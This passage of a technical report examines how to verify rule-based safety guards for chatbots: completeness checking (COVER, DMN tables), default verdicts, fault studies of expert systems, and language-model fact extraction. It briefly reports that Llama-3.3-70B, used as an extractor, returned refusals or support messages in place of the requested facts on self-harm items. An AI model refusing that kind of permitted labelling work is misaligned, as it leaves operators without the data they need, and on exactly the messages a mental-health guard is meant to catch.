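Their examples also show that exceptions can leave a case without a verdict even when several rules match it. In an invented traffic law, cars may drive at 90 km/h on workdays and 130 km/h on highways, and sports cars may drive at 320 km/h on highways. In the first version, the highway rule overrides the workday rule, the sports-car rule overrides the highway rule, and the workday rule overrides the sports-car rule. A sports car on a highway on a workday matches all three rules, but each is overridden by another, so none sets a limit. L4 stops when it detects this cycle.

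The same thing would happen in the running example if R1 gave way to R2, R2 to R5 and R5 to R1. A reply that stated an excessive dose for a child with a warning symptom would match all three rules and get no verdict. A checker that tested only the rules' conditions would count the case as covered. Giving each rule a different priority number prevents such cycles.

### COVER's shortcuts

COVER, which dates from 1989, avoids listing every combination. It tries only combinations of facts that the existing rules suggest are related, starting with the smallest. Once it finds an uncovered combination, it skips every larger one that contains it.

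Preece and colleagues illustrate this with three rules about people at a university:

- Someone who is enrolled and has no bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
- Someone who has a degree and is not enrolled is staff.
- Someone who has a degree and teaches is a professor.

COVER starts with single values and finds that no rule mentions people who do not teach. It reports "does not teach" as a missing case and skips every larger combination that includes it. It never tries enrolment and teaching as a pair, because no rule mentions them together. Among the remaining pairs, it finds that people who are not enrolled and have no degree match no rule.

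On real rule sets, COVER generated far fewer combinations than the total possible. It generated about 11,000 for the set with 49 parameters. For another, with 16 parameters of six values each, it generated about 168,000 out of a possible 2.8 trillion.

Starting with the smallest combinations can make a report too broad. For example, "does not teach" covers undergraduates who do not teach, whom the first rule already matches, and staff who do not teach, whom the second rule matches. The report should single out people who do not teach, are enrolled and already have a degree, such as many graduate students.

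By the same logic, COVER would report "patient group unknown" in the running example. This describes six cases, five of which already have a verdict. If the staff then add a rule that refers every reply about a patient whose group is unknown, they close the gap, but the new rule contradicts existing rules in the other five cases.

COVER can miss a gap because it tries only related facts together. Suppose another guard has one rule that passes any stated dose for an adult, and a second that passes any stated dose for a patient who takes no other medicine. Neither rule covers a dose for a child who takes another medicine. If no rule tests the patient group and other medicines together, COVER never tries that combination. If no rule mentioned children, or none mentioned other medicines, that would hint at the gap, but rules about replies without a dose might mention both.

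COVER may overlook a missing rule if the existing rules do not link the facts that rule would test, as the child in this example shows. Preece and colleagues concede this, although they also write that the shortcuts never lose a missing case. They defend the shortcut because treating every set of facts as related can produce a large number of meaningless reports. That is a fair argument for a rule set with 49 parameters, but the risk is unnecessary for a guard with only a few facts.

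### Decision tables as boxes

In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables*, Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2016) search for gaps geometrically. They treat each input column of a decision table as an axis, so each rule in a table with two input columns is a rectangle. In a small lending table, for example, one axis is the applicant's income and the other is the size of the loan. Two rules can fire together where their rectangles overlap, and any area that no rectangle covers is a gap. An applicant with an income of 200 who wants to borrow 2,000 falls into such a gap. The method also works for columns with named values, since each value can have its own section of the axis.

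To find the gaps, the program moves a line along the income axis and stops wherever a rectangle begins or ends. Between two consecutive stops, the line always crosses the same rectangles, so the program can treat that strip as a unit. Within the strip, it moves along the loan axis and records every stretch that none of those rectangles covers. If the table has more columns, it repeats the procedure for each one. It then merges neighbouring gaps where it can, so the user sees one large missing rule instead of several small ones.

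This also exposes mistakes at boundaries. If one rule covers patients under 12 and another covers patients over 12, neither covers a patient who is exactly 12.

Calvanese and colleagues tested the program on tables of about 500 to 1,500 rules derived from the records of 235,629 loans. They created gaps by narrowing a condition in a tenth of the rules. The search took 0.16 seconds for 499 rules with three columns and 18 seconds for 1,496 rules with seven. A hand-written guard is unlikely to have 1,500 rules, but it may well have more than seven facts; Lyu and colleagues' mental-health guard has sixteen. The number of strips can multiply with every column.

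How a checker groups its findings also affects how much people have to read. For a table with 1,492 rules and three columns, the program reported 812 sets of overlapping rules. An imitation of the output of Signavio, a commercial editor, contained 23,115 entries because it listed every pair within a larger overlap, sometimes more than once.

A solver such as Z3 gives an example when it finds the conditions satisfiable. A checker can exclude that example and run the solver again until there are none left. Calvanese and colleagues considered using a solver but objected that it gives only a yes or no and does not point out the missing rules, which is too harsh a criticism. The geometric method still has an advantage with numerical facts, because it returns a whole empty region where the solver returns one point at a time.

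### Gaps that need no rule

Many of the gaps a checker reports are harmless, some because the case cannot occur. Besides the pregnant man, who is impossible by definition, Suwa and colleagues mention an alcoholic infant, who is impossible in practice.

*Semantic DMN* (Calvanese, Montali and colleagues, 2018) gives an example based on the rules for cargo ships entering a Dutch port. The rules are set out in a table and depend on a ship's length, its draught (how deep it sits in the water), its capacity and the cargo residue on board. No rule covers a ship at least 320 metres long with a draught of 10 metres or less, so the table looks incomplete. But if the checker also uses a list of the eight existing ship types and their dimensions, it finds the table complete, because no ship that long has so small a draught. If a shipyard built a ninth type, the table might no longer be complete.

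A guard's staff could not rely on such a list, because a chatbot can describe a ship that no yard could build.

In other cases the right response is to do nothing. Temporal's rules for moderating posts can only make a verdict stricter, so a harmless post should match none of them. A coverage check would still report this as a gap. Sometimes it is unclear from the rules whether an omission is deliberate. The traffic law in L4 sets no limit for a car on an ordinary road on a Sunday, which could mean that drivers may go as fast as they like or could be an oversight. R4 avoids this doubt by explicitly passing replies that state no dose and involve no warning symptom.

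A checker that does not follow chains of rules reports more false gaps. Suppose one rule refers all replies about children, a second marks all other replies as "general", and a third passes replies marked "general". Every reply gets a verdict. But a checker that looked only at the first and third rules, which give the verdicts, would report a missing rule for replies that are neither about children nor marked "general", although no such replies exist.

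Suwa and colleagues recommended that an expert go through the reported gaps, mark the real ones and explain why the others are acceptable. The program should store the explanations and use them in later checks. Somebody should also review a guard's stored explanations whenever the chatbot's task changes. For example, the explanation that nobody asks about children may stop being true when the company launches a children's syrup.

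### What a complete table leaves out

Suppose the staff write the missing rule, and the checker reports that all 18 cases have a verdict. The rules still miss situations that the table doesn't list, such as when the man with the headache had already taken a cold remedy. The draft can also create such a situation by recommending a tablet together with the company's hot lemon drink, which contains the same active ingredient. No fact records the second product, so R3 passes the draft for an adult with no warning symptom. Neither a solver nor COVER nor the geometric method would find anything missing from the table.

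Preece calls this a fundamental limitation of all such checkers, which can inspect the existing rules but have no information about the real world. Other definitions of completeness include this limitation. van Soest, in *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base*, calls a set of rules complete if it lacks nothing "with respect to the current contents of the knowledge base". Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, argue that a practical rule base can never capture a whole subject but can be complete for a stated set of questions. A guard's staff could likewise state what their table covers, for example "replies that recommend one product to one person".

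Adding the missing fact to the table does not reveal the gap. Suppose the staff add the fact "second product with the same ingredient", with the values "yes", "no" and "unknown", which brings the table to 54 cases. R3 does not mention this fact, so it accepts all three values, and the checker reports that all 54 cases have a verdict. The draft with the lemon drink still passes. The checker reports gaps only after somebody adds the condition "no second product" to R3. It then finds two, one for "yes" and one for "unknown".

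One of van Soest's checks requires every fact, and every value on a fact's list, to occur in at least one rule, so it would flag the new fact as unused. But it can only do so after someone has thought of the second product and added the fact.

### Choosing a default verdict

Until someone writes the missing rule, the guard still needs a default verdict, which it gives when no rule fires on a draft. The staff in the running example have not chosen one, and the best choice depends on who the patient turns out to be.

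| Default verdict | If the patient is an adult | If the patient is a child |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The user gets a suitable answer | The parent gets an adult dose |
| Block | The user gets no answer | The parent gets no dose and nobody to ask |
| Refer | The user has to ask a pharmacist about an ordinary dose | The pharmacist can ask the child's age and correct the dose |

Choosing **default pass** means assuming that anything the rule writers did not think of is harmless. This can be reasonable if the rules cover a few specific faults and another check has already evaluated the text, as in Temporal's recipe. It is a poor assumption for the running example, where the draft that no rule covers states a dose and nobody knows who will take it.

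**Default block** assumes the opposite. In the port example, the rules do not mention the very largest ships, and Calvanese and colleagues take this to mean that those ships may not enter. The port at least tells a ship that it has refused entry, but a chatbot user whose answer never arrives may not know why and may guess the dose.

**Default referral** withholds the unchecked dose and gives the user someone to ask, but it needs people to answer. If many users leave out the patient's age, the pharmacist will spend much of the day confirming routine doses, such as one tablet for an adult with a headache. The table of cases cannot show how often users will leave out the age. *ATA* suggests a more selective approach, in which a person reviews a decision if it depends on a critical condition, such as whether someone was seriously injured. This would also send a person some cases that the rules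 already cover.

Failing closed means treating an unknown fact or an uncovered case in the more cautious way. In the running example, blocking and referring both fail closed, but they do not protect the user equally well. The more cautious verdict is the one that does less harm if the guess about the patient is wrong. For a parent with a feverish child, that is probably a referral.

Since this gap comes from missing information, the company could also have the chatbot ask who the medicine is for. With the answer, the draft would fall under R3 or R5.

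Another approach is to give the unknown fact a default value. Van Soest quotes a rule of this kind: if the value of X is still unknown after an attempt to establish it, conclude that it is Z. If the guard treats every unknown patient as an adult, R3 passes the draft, as a default pass would. If it treats them as a child, R5 refers the draft. Unlike a default verdict, a default value can also change the results for cases the rules already cover, because it affects every rule that tests the fact. For example, a reply that states an excessive dose for an unknown patient without a symptom currently matches only R1, which blocks it. If the guard recorded the patient as a child, R5 would fire too, and the staff would have another conflict to settle.

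### Why a catch-all rule is not an answer

The staff can raise coverage to 18 out of 18 by adding a rule without conditions, which the guard tries last. The checker reports the same coverage whether that rule is "in any other case, refer" or "in any other case, pass". It no longer reports a gap, even though nobody has decided what should happen to a reply that states a dose for an unknown patient.

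A catch-all default could have hidden a missing rule in ONCOCIN's cytoxan table. The table's default, rule 76, applied only if the patient's blood counts did not call for a lower dose. Because of that condition, the checker could report that combination C8 had no rule. C8 covers later cycles, without recent radiation, in which the blood counts do call for a lower dose. If rule 76 had applied whenever no other rule did, the table would have looked complete, and ONCOCIN would have used a rule meant for patients who did not need a lower dose to set the dose for patients who did.

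A catch-all also hides later mistakes. Suppose a colleague accidentally deletes R2, the rule for warning symptoms. Without a catch-all, the number of uncovered cases rises from one to six, and the next check shows it. With the catch-all, the checker still reports that all 18 cases are covered. But in five of them, the catch-all now sends users with a warning symptom to a pharmacist when a member of staff should have taken over.

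A guard still needs a default while running, because the extractor may crash or return a value that is not on the list, such as "teenager". The staff can keep the default and switch it off only for the coverage check, so the checker lists every case that depends on it. The pharmacist then decides each one. If the decision for the uncovered case is a referral, the staff can write it as its own rule: "within limit, patient group unknown, no warning symptom: refer". The user sees the same result as with the catch-all, but the rule now records a pharmacist's decision. If the guard also logs each use of the default, the staff can see when a reply reaches a case nobody has considered.

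## What checks have found in finished rule sets

The running example contains a gap and five conflicting cases by design, so it cannot show how common such faults are in rule sets in actual use. The best evidence comes from expert systems. Around 1990, researchers began running checkers on systems whose developers considered them finished, and planting faults in other systems to see how many the checkers would find.

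### Five delivered systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five expert systems. Three were in regular use: DISPLAN in the British health service, DMS1 at Bell Canada, and TAPES, which recommended adhesive tapes for 3M. NASA's fault-diagnosis system and NEURON, a system for neurological diagnosis, were demonstrations. The developers had delivered all five and thought they had tested them well enough, typically by running many real and invented cases.

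COVER still found errors. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, gives the number of anomalies in four of the systems.

| System | Rules and declarations | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA fault diagnosis | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

DISPLAN has 66 anomalies and DMS1 has only 17, though DMS1 is more than twice as large, so size does not explain the differences. Preece and Shinghal noticed that rule sets with variables tended to contain more anomalies, and only DISPLAN used variables extensively. A variable lets one rule apply to many things, such as every category of home assessment, and the writer may not think of them all. That is how "going home" came to have two values for a homeless patient. R1 to R5 have no variables, but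 some guard rules effectively do, such as Lyu and colleagues' rule against giving a dose for any medication the reply names.

Anomalies often pointed to real errors. According to Preece and Shinghal, the main exceptions were overlapping rules where the system always tried the more specific one first, loops the designers wanted, and missing rules for situations where the system should do nothing.

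COVER also reported missing rules for some cases that could never arise. In DMS1, it found no rule for a case where a fuse had not blown but the technician had replaced it. DMS1 asked about replacing the fuse only if it had blown, so the designer could see at once that no rule was needed. Preece's table lists no missing knowledge for DMS1, although COVER reported at least this case, so the counts may exclude some harmless reports.

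Preece reports that the checks that took the least effort to run found the highest percentage of faults in the systems surveyed. These checks detect conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses, and inputs that no rule tests. In a guard, such a check would find a rule for "teenager" when the extractor can only return "adult", "child" or "unknown".

Some errors came from unfinished changes. DISPLAN's developers had begun to allow for assessments that were irrelevant to a patient, and had added a general rule that an irrelevant category poses no problem. Another rule made the mental-state assessment irrelevant for lucid patients. These two rules implied that lucid patients have no problem with their mental state, so an existing rule that concluded the same thing was redundant, but the developers had not removed it.

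Nobody knew how many errors the five systems contained, so these results can't show what share COVER found.

### Planting faults in a satellite system

Researchers can measure that share by planting faults. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet did this in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* with GIBUS, a 207-rule system that the European Space Agency had commissioned to monitor satellite batteries. GIBUS detected problems such as excessive discharge, which in extreme cases can destroy a satellite, and advised the operator.

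Its developers had already removed almost all of its faults, so the researchers treated it as correct and made three faulty copies. Different people experienced in debugging such systems planted 25 or 26 faults in each copy, 77 in total. They took care not to consider what the tools could detect.

The researchers then used three tools on each copy. SACCO, a consistency checker, checked for problems such as conflicts, redundant rules, loops and illegal values. A simple completeness checker recorded whether the rules used each property as an input, a result or both, and compared this with the property's intended use. SYCOJET generated test cases, and the researchers compared each faulty copy's results with those of the original.

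Together, the tools led the researchers to 55 of the 77 faults, or 71%.

| Type of fault | Planted | Found with consistency checker | Found with completeness checker | Found with tests | Found with any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong property | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong named value | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
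| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **All faults** | **77** | **30** | **26** | **25** | **55** |

Deleting a rule is the most direct way to create a gap, and only the completeness checker found any of the deletions. The tests may have been better than this result suggests. To avoid an unfair advantage, the researchers did not count a deletion as found if the only sign of it was that a rule had fired in the original and not in the copy.

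Even the largest set, with 38 tests, was expected to fire only 46% of the rules in GIBUS. In one copy, it exposed fewer faults than a set of 29 tests.

Preece and colleagues call the overlap between the tools "quite small" and recommend using all three. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece later put the overlap at less than 29% of the faults found. But the original tables show that two or more tools found 24 of the 55 faults (44%). The recommendation still holds because each tool found faults that the others missed. The completeness checker alone found 13, the tests alone 10 and the consistency checker alone 8.

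### Why wrong numbers escaped

All three tools missed nine of the ten wrong numbers. Neither checker could detect this kind of fault, because a rule with a wrong number can still be consistent with the others and leave no gaps.

Suppose the staff in the running example want a single-dose limit of 1,000 mg but type 1,100. The table still has the same 18 cases, and the same rules fire in each. A draft that recommends 1,050 mg now falls under a "within limit" case. If the draft is for an adult with no warning symptom, R3 passes it.

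Tests can find such a mistake, but SYCOJET chose its values at random. If a tester picked doses at random between 0 and 5,000 mg, only about one in 50 would fall between the correct limit and the mistyped one. Testing the numbers that appear in the rules is much more efficient. The rule would accept a dose of exactly 1,100 mg, and a pharmacist who knew the limit would see the mistake.

### What the checks cost

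Interpreting the consistency checker's results took people about two hours per copy and exposed an average of about ten faults. The completeness checker's results took about four hours per copy and exposed about nine faults, while the test results took about two days and exposed about eight. The consistency checker's reports were quick to use because they identified the faulty rule and the part of it that was wrong. After a failed test, the researchers had to work backwards through GIBUS's reasoning to find the cause.

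These times don't include getting information from experts. Two battery experts had each given an interview of about four hours for an earlier project, but the interviews produced little that SACCO could use. They took place long after the system was built, and the experts had trouble remembering the details. The researchers therefore used only the SACCO checks that depended least on expert knowledge. People who write a guard's rules could avoid this problem by recording which values exclude each other as they write.

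The experiment probably overstates how well the checkers work. The researchers took the intended use of each property from the correct version of GIBUS, but a real project has no correct version. They also ignored any anomaly that appeared in the correct version, which removed many of the false alarms that an expert would normally have to sort out. But they used a very basic completeness checker, and a better one might have found more.

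### A small system where testing won

An earlier experiment at the University of Minnesota produced unfavorable results for checkers. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai planted faults in the specification, design and finished program of a 41-rule system for manufacturing computer chips. Preece gives the percentage of faults that each method found.

| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
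|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Tests based on the structure of the rules | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Tests based on what the system should do | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Preece offers two reasons for the checker's poor result. The checker was very basic and only compared pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy, so it could not have found a missing rule. The system was also small enough for the testers to try every possible case, which is rarely feasible in industry.

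Both explanations are reasonable, but a small guard is more like the Minnesota system than like GIBUS. A pharmacist can read the verdicts for all 18 cases in the running example in a few minutes, and can notice a wrong rule that no checker would report. For a guard of that size, this review is more useful than any checker. Lyu and colleagues' guard has far too many combinations for anyone to read, so reviewers would need a program to narrow them down.

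Testing did less well on ONCOCIN, where the number of paths through the rules grew quickly. Preece describes an analysis in which 4 of ONCOCIN's rules allowed at least 30 paths and 29 rules allowed at least 8,163. The developers built a program called ScriptGen that used knowledge of the treatment protocols to generate realistic series of patient visits. When they planted ten errors that an expert had suggested as likely, ScriptGen's tests found five.

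ScriptGen could not detect redundant rules, and redundancy could keep it from finding other errors. If the staff in the running example had entered R1 twice and then broken one copy, the other copy would still block excessive doses, so every test would pass. Preece therefore recommends running a rule checker before generating tests.

### Reading rules with and without a tool

Many developers did neither and had an expert read the rules instead. Preece cites a survey of business developers in which this was the most common way to check an expert system.

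The American company SAIC tested how well a checker helps people find faults in rules. Its report, *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, describes the study as the first known behavioural experiment on a method of this kind. Groups of developers and subject experts searched for planted faults in two systems from the nuclear power industry. Some groups had only the rules to read, while others also had the checker's output.

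According to Preece, groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, took 18% less time, and reported half as many faults that did not exist. Groups using VERITE, an improved version of COVER, found 59% of the planted faults. Groups using MetaCheck, a more advanced checker that the researchers only simulated, found 69%. These figures imply that groups without a checker found roughly a third.

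That is a poor result for people who knew they were looking for faults. A colleague who reads a guard's rules before release may well do worse, although a guard with five rules is much easier to read than a system for a nuclear plant. SAIC did not compare the checkers with testing, so its results do not show which a team should try first.

### Real errors in NASA's rules

Planted faults may differ from the mistakes people make on their own. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, looked for genuine errors in the NASA system that Preece and Shinghal also checked. Its 104 rules diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas thrusters that let astronauts move outside a spacecraft. Because the system was a demonstration prototype, nobody had tested it exhaustively, and it was likely to contain more errors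 than a system ready for use.

Many of the errors were small slips. One rule recorded "thruster" instead of the consistent "thrusters", two rules had the same name, and four rules required a component to be off when it should have been on. The program contained dozens of nearly identical rules that differed only in their inputs and outputs, and Rushby and Crow point out that writing such rules by hand is error-prone. A checker can find many such slips. COVER, for example, found a rule with "off" in place of "on".

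More serious errors came from the rules' unchecked assumption that exactly one of the backpack's three command sources (two hand controls and a gyroscope) was active. If none was active, the program went into an endless loop. If more than one was active, it reported that the backpack was working correctly without running any tests, so critical faults could go unnoticed.

A guard whose default verdict is pass can fail in the same way. If a reply concerns both a mother and her son and the extractor returns "adult and child", a value that no rule expects, the guard may send the reply without checking either dose. Rushby and Crow argue that a program should explicitly test its basic assumptions, or at least not appear to work normally when they fail. In the running example, the staff could add a fact for the number of patients and refer any reply that concerns more than one.

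COVER seems not to have reported these unexpected combinations, since Preece lists no missing knowledge for the NASA system. This is a good reason to run a guard on strange inputs even after a checker finds no gaps.

The program also depended on its version of CLIPS happening to keep rules of equal priority in the order the developers wrote them. The CLIPS documentation warned against relying on this, and some reorderings made the program fail completely. Rushby and Crow suggested a test mode that would put such rules in random order. People who maintain a guard can likewise shuffle rules of equal priority and rerun their tests. If a verdict changes, they have found a conflict that the original order had hidden.

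Preece objects that the study gives no reliable evidence about how well each method works, because nobody controlled which faults the program contained. That is true of detection rates, but the study still provides examples of real mistakes, and the worst of them involved inputs that the rule writers had not expected.

### From the laboratory to live use

A system can also pass its evaluation and then fail in practice. Preece says this happened to both MYCIN and XCON, a system that worked out the components for customers' computer orders. XCON's tests had covered too few situations. MYCIN's evaluators had shown that it could diagnose as well as an expert, but they had not tried it in the setting where doctors would use it. A guard's staff could make the same mistake by testing it only on replies they wrote themselves.

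The percentages from these experiments are a poor guide to how many faults a new guard will contain. Preece considers the results almost impossible to combine, because the studies used different kinds of systems, different checkers and slightly different kinds of planted faults. Three faulty copies of GIBUS are also too few for statistical confidence. The COVER results support the more modest conclusion that a rule set can pass its developers' tests, go into daily use and still contain conflicts and gaps that a program can find.

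These counts don't show how often a fault affected anyone. DISPLAN's 40 conflicts might have involved patients staff saw every day or combinations that almost never occurred. The counts also exclude mistakes in reading text, because GIBUS worked from battery measurements and DMS1, like MYCIN, asked its user questions.

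## Turning a model's text into the facts that rules test

A proof about a rule set holds only for the facts the extractor supplies. If the extractor records a child as an adult, a solver's proof about R3 is still correct, but the parent gets an adult dose for the child.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes the same problem in a system for labelling training data. A language model records ten facts about a user's request and a draft reply, and eight fixed rules turn them into a verdict. One rule calls a refusal justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asked for a method. If the model has misread a harmless request, the rule still calls the refusal justified, and a solver finds nothing wrong with the rules. When the same two conditions hold, another rule calls any substantive answer harmful, because no fact records whether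 the answer offered a safe alternative, and a solver cannot recover that distinction from the recorded facts.

An extractor can use text patterns, a language model or both, and many systems then check the format of the result. The table shows a typical error for each in the running example.

| Method | What it can establish | A typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | The reply contains certain words, or a number of a certain shape | Records no dose for "two of the strong ones" |
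| Format check | Every fact has a value from its list | Accepts "adult" for a reply about a child |
| Language model | What the reply probably means | Records a warning symptom because the reply says "stop if your face swells" |

### Text patterns

Text patterns take little compute and always give the same result for the same text. However, they can miss something that is worded differently and match unrelated text that looks similar. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tested a pattern-based guard on 29 email drafts, looking for personal data and for promises that broke company policy. The paper's published rates correspond to the guard catching 11 of 16 violations and blocking 4 of 13 harmless drafts.

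The guard missed a card number with dots between the digits, a bank account number in lower case, and the sentence "I assure you that you will be fully reimbursed", which matched no phrase on its list. It blocked harmless drafts because a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number looked like card numbers. The team wrote 11 of the 29 drafts specifically to defeat the patterns, so the rates are a poor guide to how the guard would perform on ordinary email. The kinds of error are more informative, and reducing one kind can increase the other. A looser pattern for card numbers would catch more cards but probably also more order references.

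*PL-Guard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in patterns that detect refusals by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". These patterns can count a hedged answer as a partial refusal. A medicine chatbot that wrote "I'm sorry you have a headache" and then gave a dose could trigger one.

Patterns work best when the fact is about the exact text, such as whether a reply contains the number 988. Even then, a match shows only that the number is there, and a reply that told the user not to bother calling 988 would also match.

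### Format checks

Language models usually return extracted facts as JSON, a text format for data with named fields. In a format check, a program confirms that the JSON is well formed, that all the required fields are there and that each value is of a permitted kind. Some teams check only that the JSON is well formed.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew and for compliance staff. The prototype gave a language model the whole log in a single prompt and asked for the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, and people who read the summaries found them plausible, but no output met the data contract, the agreed list of sections that had to be present and have content. Required sections had missing fields or empty lists, so an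 incoming crew member would have found no record of events or unfinished tasks, even after a busy shift.

The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether the log already contained its value. It did for more than half the fields. Times, severity levels and the operators' own descriptions needed no interpretation, so ordinary software could copy them. The team used the model only for questions that required judgment, such as whether an issue was still open at the end of the shift. When the software combined the copied values with the model's answers, a copied value always overrode anything the model had written in that field.

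This raised compliance from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operators had logged no system conditions. The sections stayed empty, so a reader could not tell whether nothing had happened or the software had failed. The team made the program write an entry saying what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and compliance eventually reached 100%.

The evaluation used 15 synthetic logs, so it does not show how the system would handle real ones. The 100% figure measures only whether the required sections had content. The copied fields matched the log in every test, but Microsoft gives no such figure for the model's own judgments.

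Both repairs would suit the running example. The extractor could copy "1,000 mg" from the reply, and ordinary code could compare it with the label's limit. The staff could also make sure that a missing answer from the extractor is never recorded as "warning symptom: no".

A strict format can lose information. In the email system that Grynets and colleagues studied, the format for incoming messages had no field for attachments, so the program discarded them without reporting an error. A medicine guard with a single field for the patient could lose information about a second patient in the same way. Grynets and colleagues recommend that programs reject unknown fields during development, so that developers notice what is missing.

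A record can pass every format check and still be false. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 language models texts, questions and a required format, then compared each value in the answers with a reference. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 followed the format 99.97% of the time. In averages that give complex records more weight, it got 82.5% of the values right, and every value was right in 48.6% of the records. In one record from a meeting, a model made an error that no format check could have caught, giving a product's target age as 25 to 35 when the participants had put it at 15 to 35.

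These figures probably overstate the errors a guard's extractor would make. Singh and colleagues counted "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American", a problem that rarely arises when a fact has only three permitted values. They also ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, and newer models may do better. Forcing three of the models to follow the format made little difference to accuracy, changing the share of correct values on meeting transcripts by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

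### Language models as extractors

A language model can recognise "the same again at bedtime" as a dose, which no practical list of patterns would cover. But *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models apply written policies to conversations, found that they often matched a keyword without checking who had said it, whether the speaker was affirming or denying it, or whether the rule applied at all. A medicine guard runs into all of these problems. For example, "You don't mention any swelling" and "my sister's face swelled up" both mention swelling, but neither reports it as the patient's symptom.

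A model may also add a fact that the text does not support. The *CPUNeSy* system (2026) compares each fact a model proposes with the source before a solver can use it. For some kinds of text, this check relies on a language model, which can make the same mistakes as the first model.

Lyu and Rahmani measured some of these errors by comparing the facts that Llama-3.3-70B recorded about 200 requests with the most common answer among six human raters. The model matched the raters on whether a request was set in a fictional story in all 191 cases that could be scored, though only 12 of those were fiction. It matched them on whether the user was asking for explicit steps in 139 of 182 cases. In the other 43, the model recorded a request for steps where the raters had seen none.

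These errors are worse than the accuracy figure suggests because they push verdicts in one direction. Under the eight rules, any substantive answer to a request for steps on a sensitive topic counts as "harmful". Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often the errors changed a final label.

### How errors add up

Suppose a guard uses sixteen facts and its extractor gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all sixteen are right is 0.98<sup>16</sup>, or about 72%. More than a quarter of replies would reach the rules with at least one wrong fact. To get all sixteen right 98% of the time, the extractor would need to get each one right about 99.9% of the time.

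The same calculation gives a worse result with measured rates. Lyu and Rahmani's five yes-or-no facts about a request had accuracies between 76% and 100%, which multiply to about 54%.

The sixteen-fact example assumes that extraction errors are independent, which they probably aren't. The share of replies with entirely correct facts could be anywhere from 68%, if no reply had more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell on the same replies. Errors tend to occur in the same reply when they have a common cause. For example, an extractor that mistakes a child for an adult may also compare the dose with the wrong limit.

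Lyu and Rahmani found a clear case of this. For 8 of the 200 requests, the model returned a refusal or a message of support instead of facts, so all six facts about each of those requests were missing. All eight were among the 22 requests that the data set marked as harmful and about self-harm. The failure rate was 4% overall and 36% in that group. Such clustering leaves more of the other records intact, but a guard for a mental-health chatbot would lose its facts on the messages it is meant to catch.

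A wrong fact does not always produce a wrong verdict. In the running example, R4 passes any reply with no dose and no warning symptom, regardless of patient group, so an error about the patient's age does not change that verdict. Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect in their guard for mental-health chatbots when they reran the extractor with some randomness in its output. In 71.5% of the conversations where a fact changed between runs, the verdict stayed the same.

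### A guard with rules settled by clinicians

That guard is the most detailed test so far of combining rules that people have thoroughly checked with facts from a language model. The research team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and its two clinicians corrected and finalised them.

| Check | Fires when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resource | Severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Replace the reply and give crisis resources |
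| Referral | Severity is moderate or higher, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional | Keep the reply and add a referral line |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Replace the reply |
| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Replace the reply |

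If several checks fire, those that replace the reply take precedence over those that add a line. Among the three that replace the reply, the crisis check takes precedence.

Seven of the sixteen facts describe the user's message, and the other nine describe the reply. Four of the seven are yes-or-no crisis signals: an indication of crisis, acute distress, a mention of lethal means, and a question about quantities of medication. Two are grades of the user's distress and impairment, each from none to high, and the last is the context. The guard sets severity to "crisis" if any crisis signal is present, and otherwise to the higher of the two grades.

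The table of cases has 393,216 combinations. The crisis signals allow 16 combinations, the two grades allow 16, and the context has four values. Two facts about crisis resources have three valid combinations, because a reply with a recognised resource must also count as having a resource. The remaining seven yes-or-no facts allow 128 combinations. The total is therefore 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 × 128 = 393,216.

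Lyu and colleagues used a solver to prove seven properties of the rules:

1. Severity is "crisis" exactly when there is a crisis signal.
2. Severity is never lower than either grade.
3. Without a crisis signal, severity equals the higher grade.
4. Without a crisis signal, two elevated grades do not raise severity above the higher one.
5. Without a crisis signal, severity never exceeds "high".
6. If the reply has no recognised resource, the crisis check fires whenever severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm. It never fires otherwise.
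7. In a context of disordered eating, the crisis check never fires below "crisis" severity.

The list covers less than its length suggests. The fourth property is a special case of the third, and the fifth follows from the third because neither grade goes above "high". None of the seven concerns the medication or non-reinforcement checks. The properties are mainly useful for catching accidental changes when somebody edits the rules. For instance, the last one protects an exception that a clinician had asked for.

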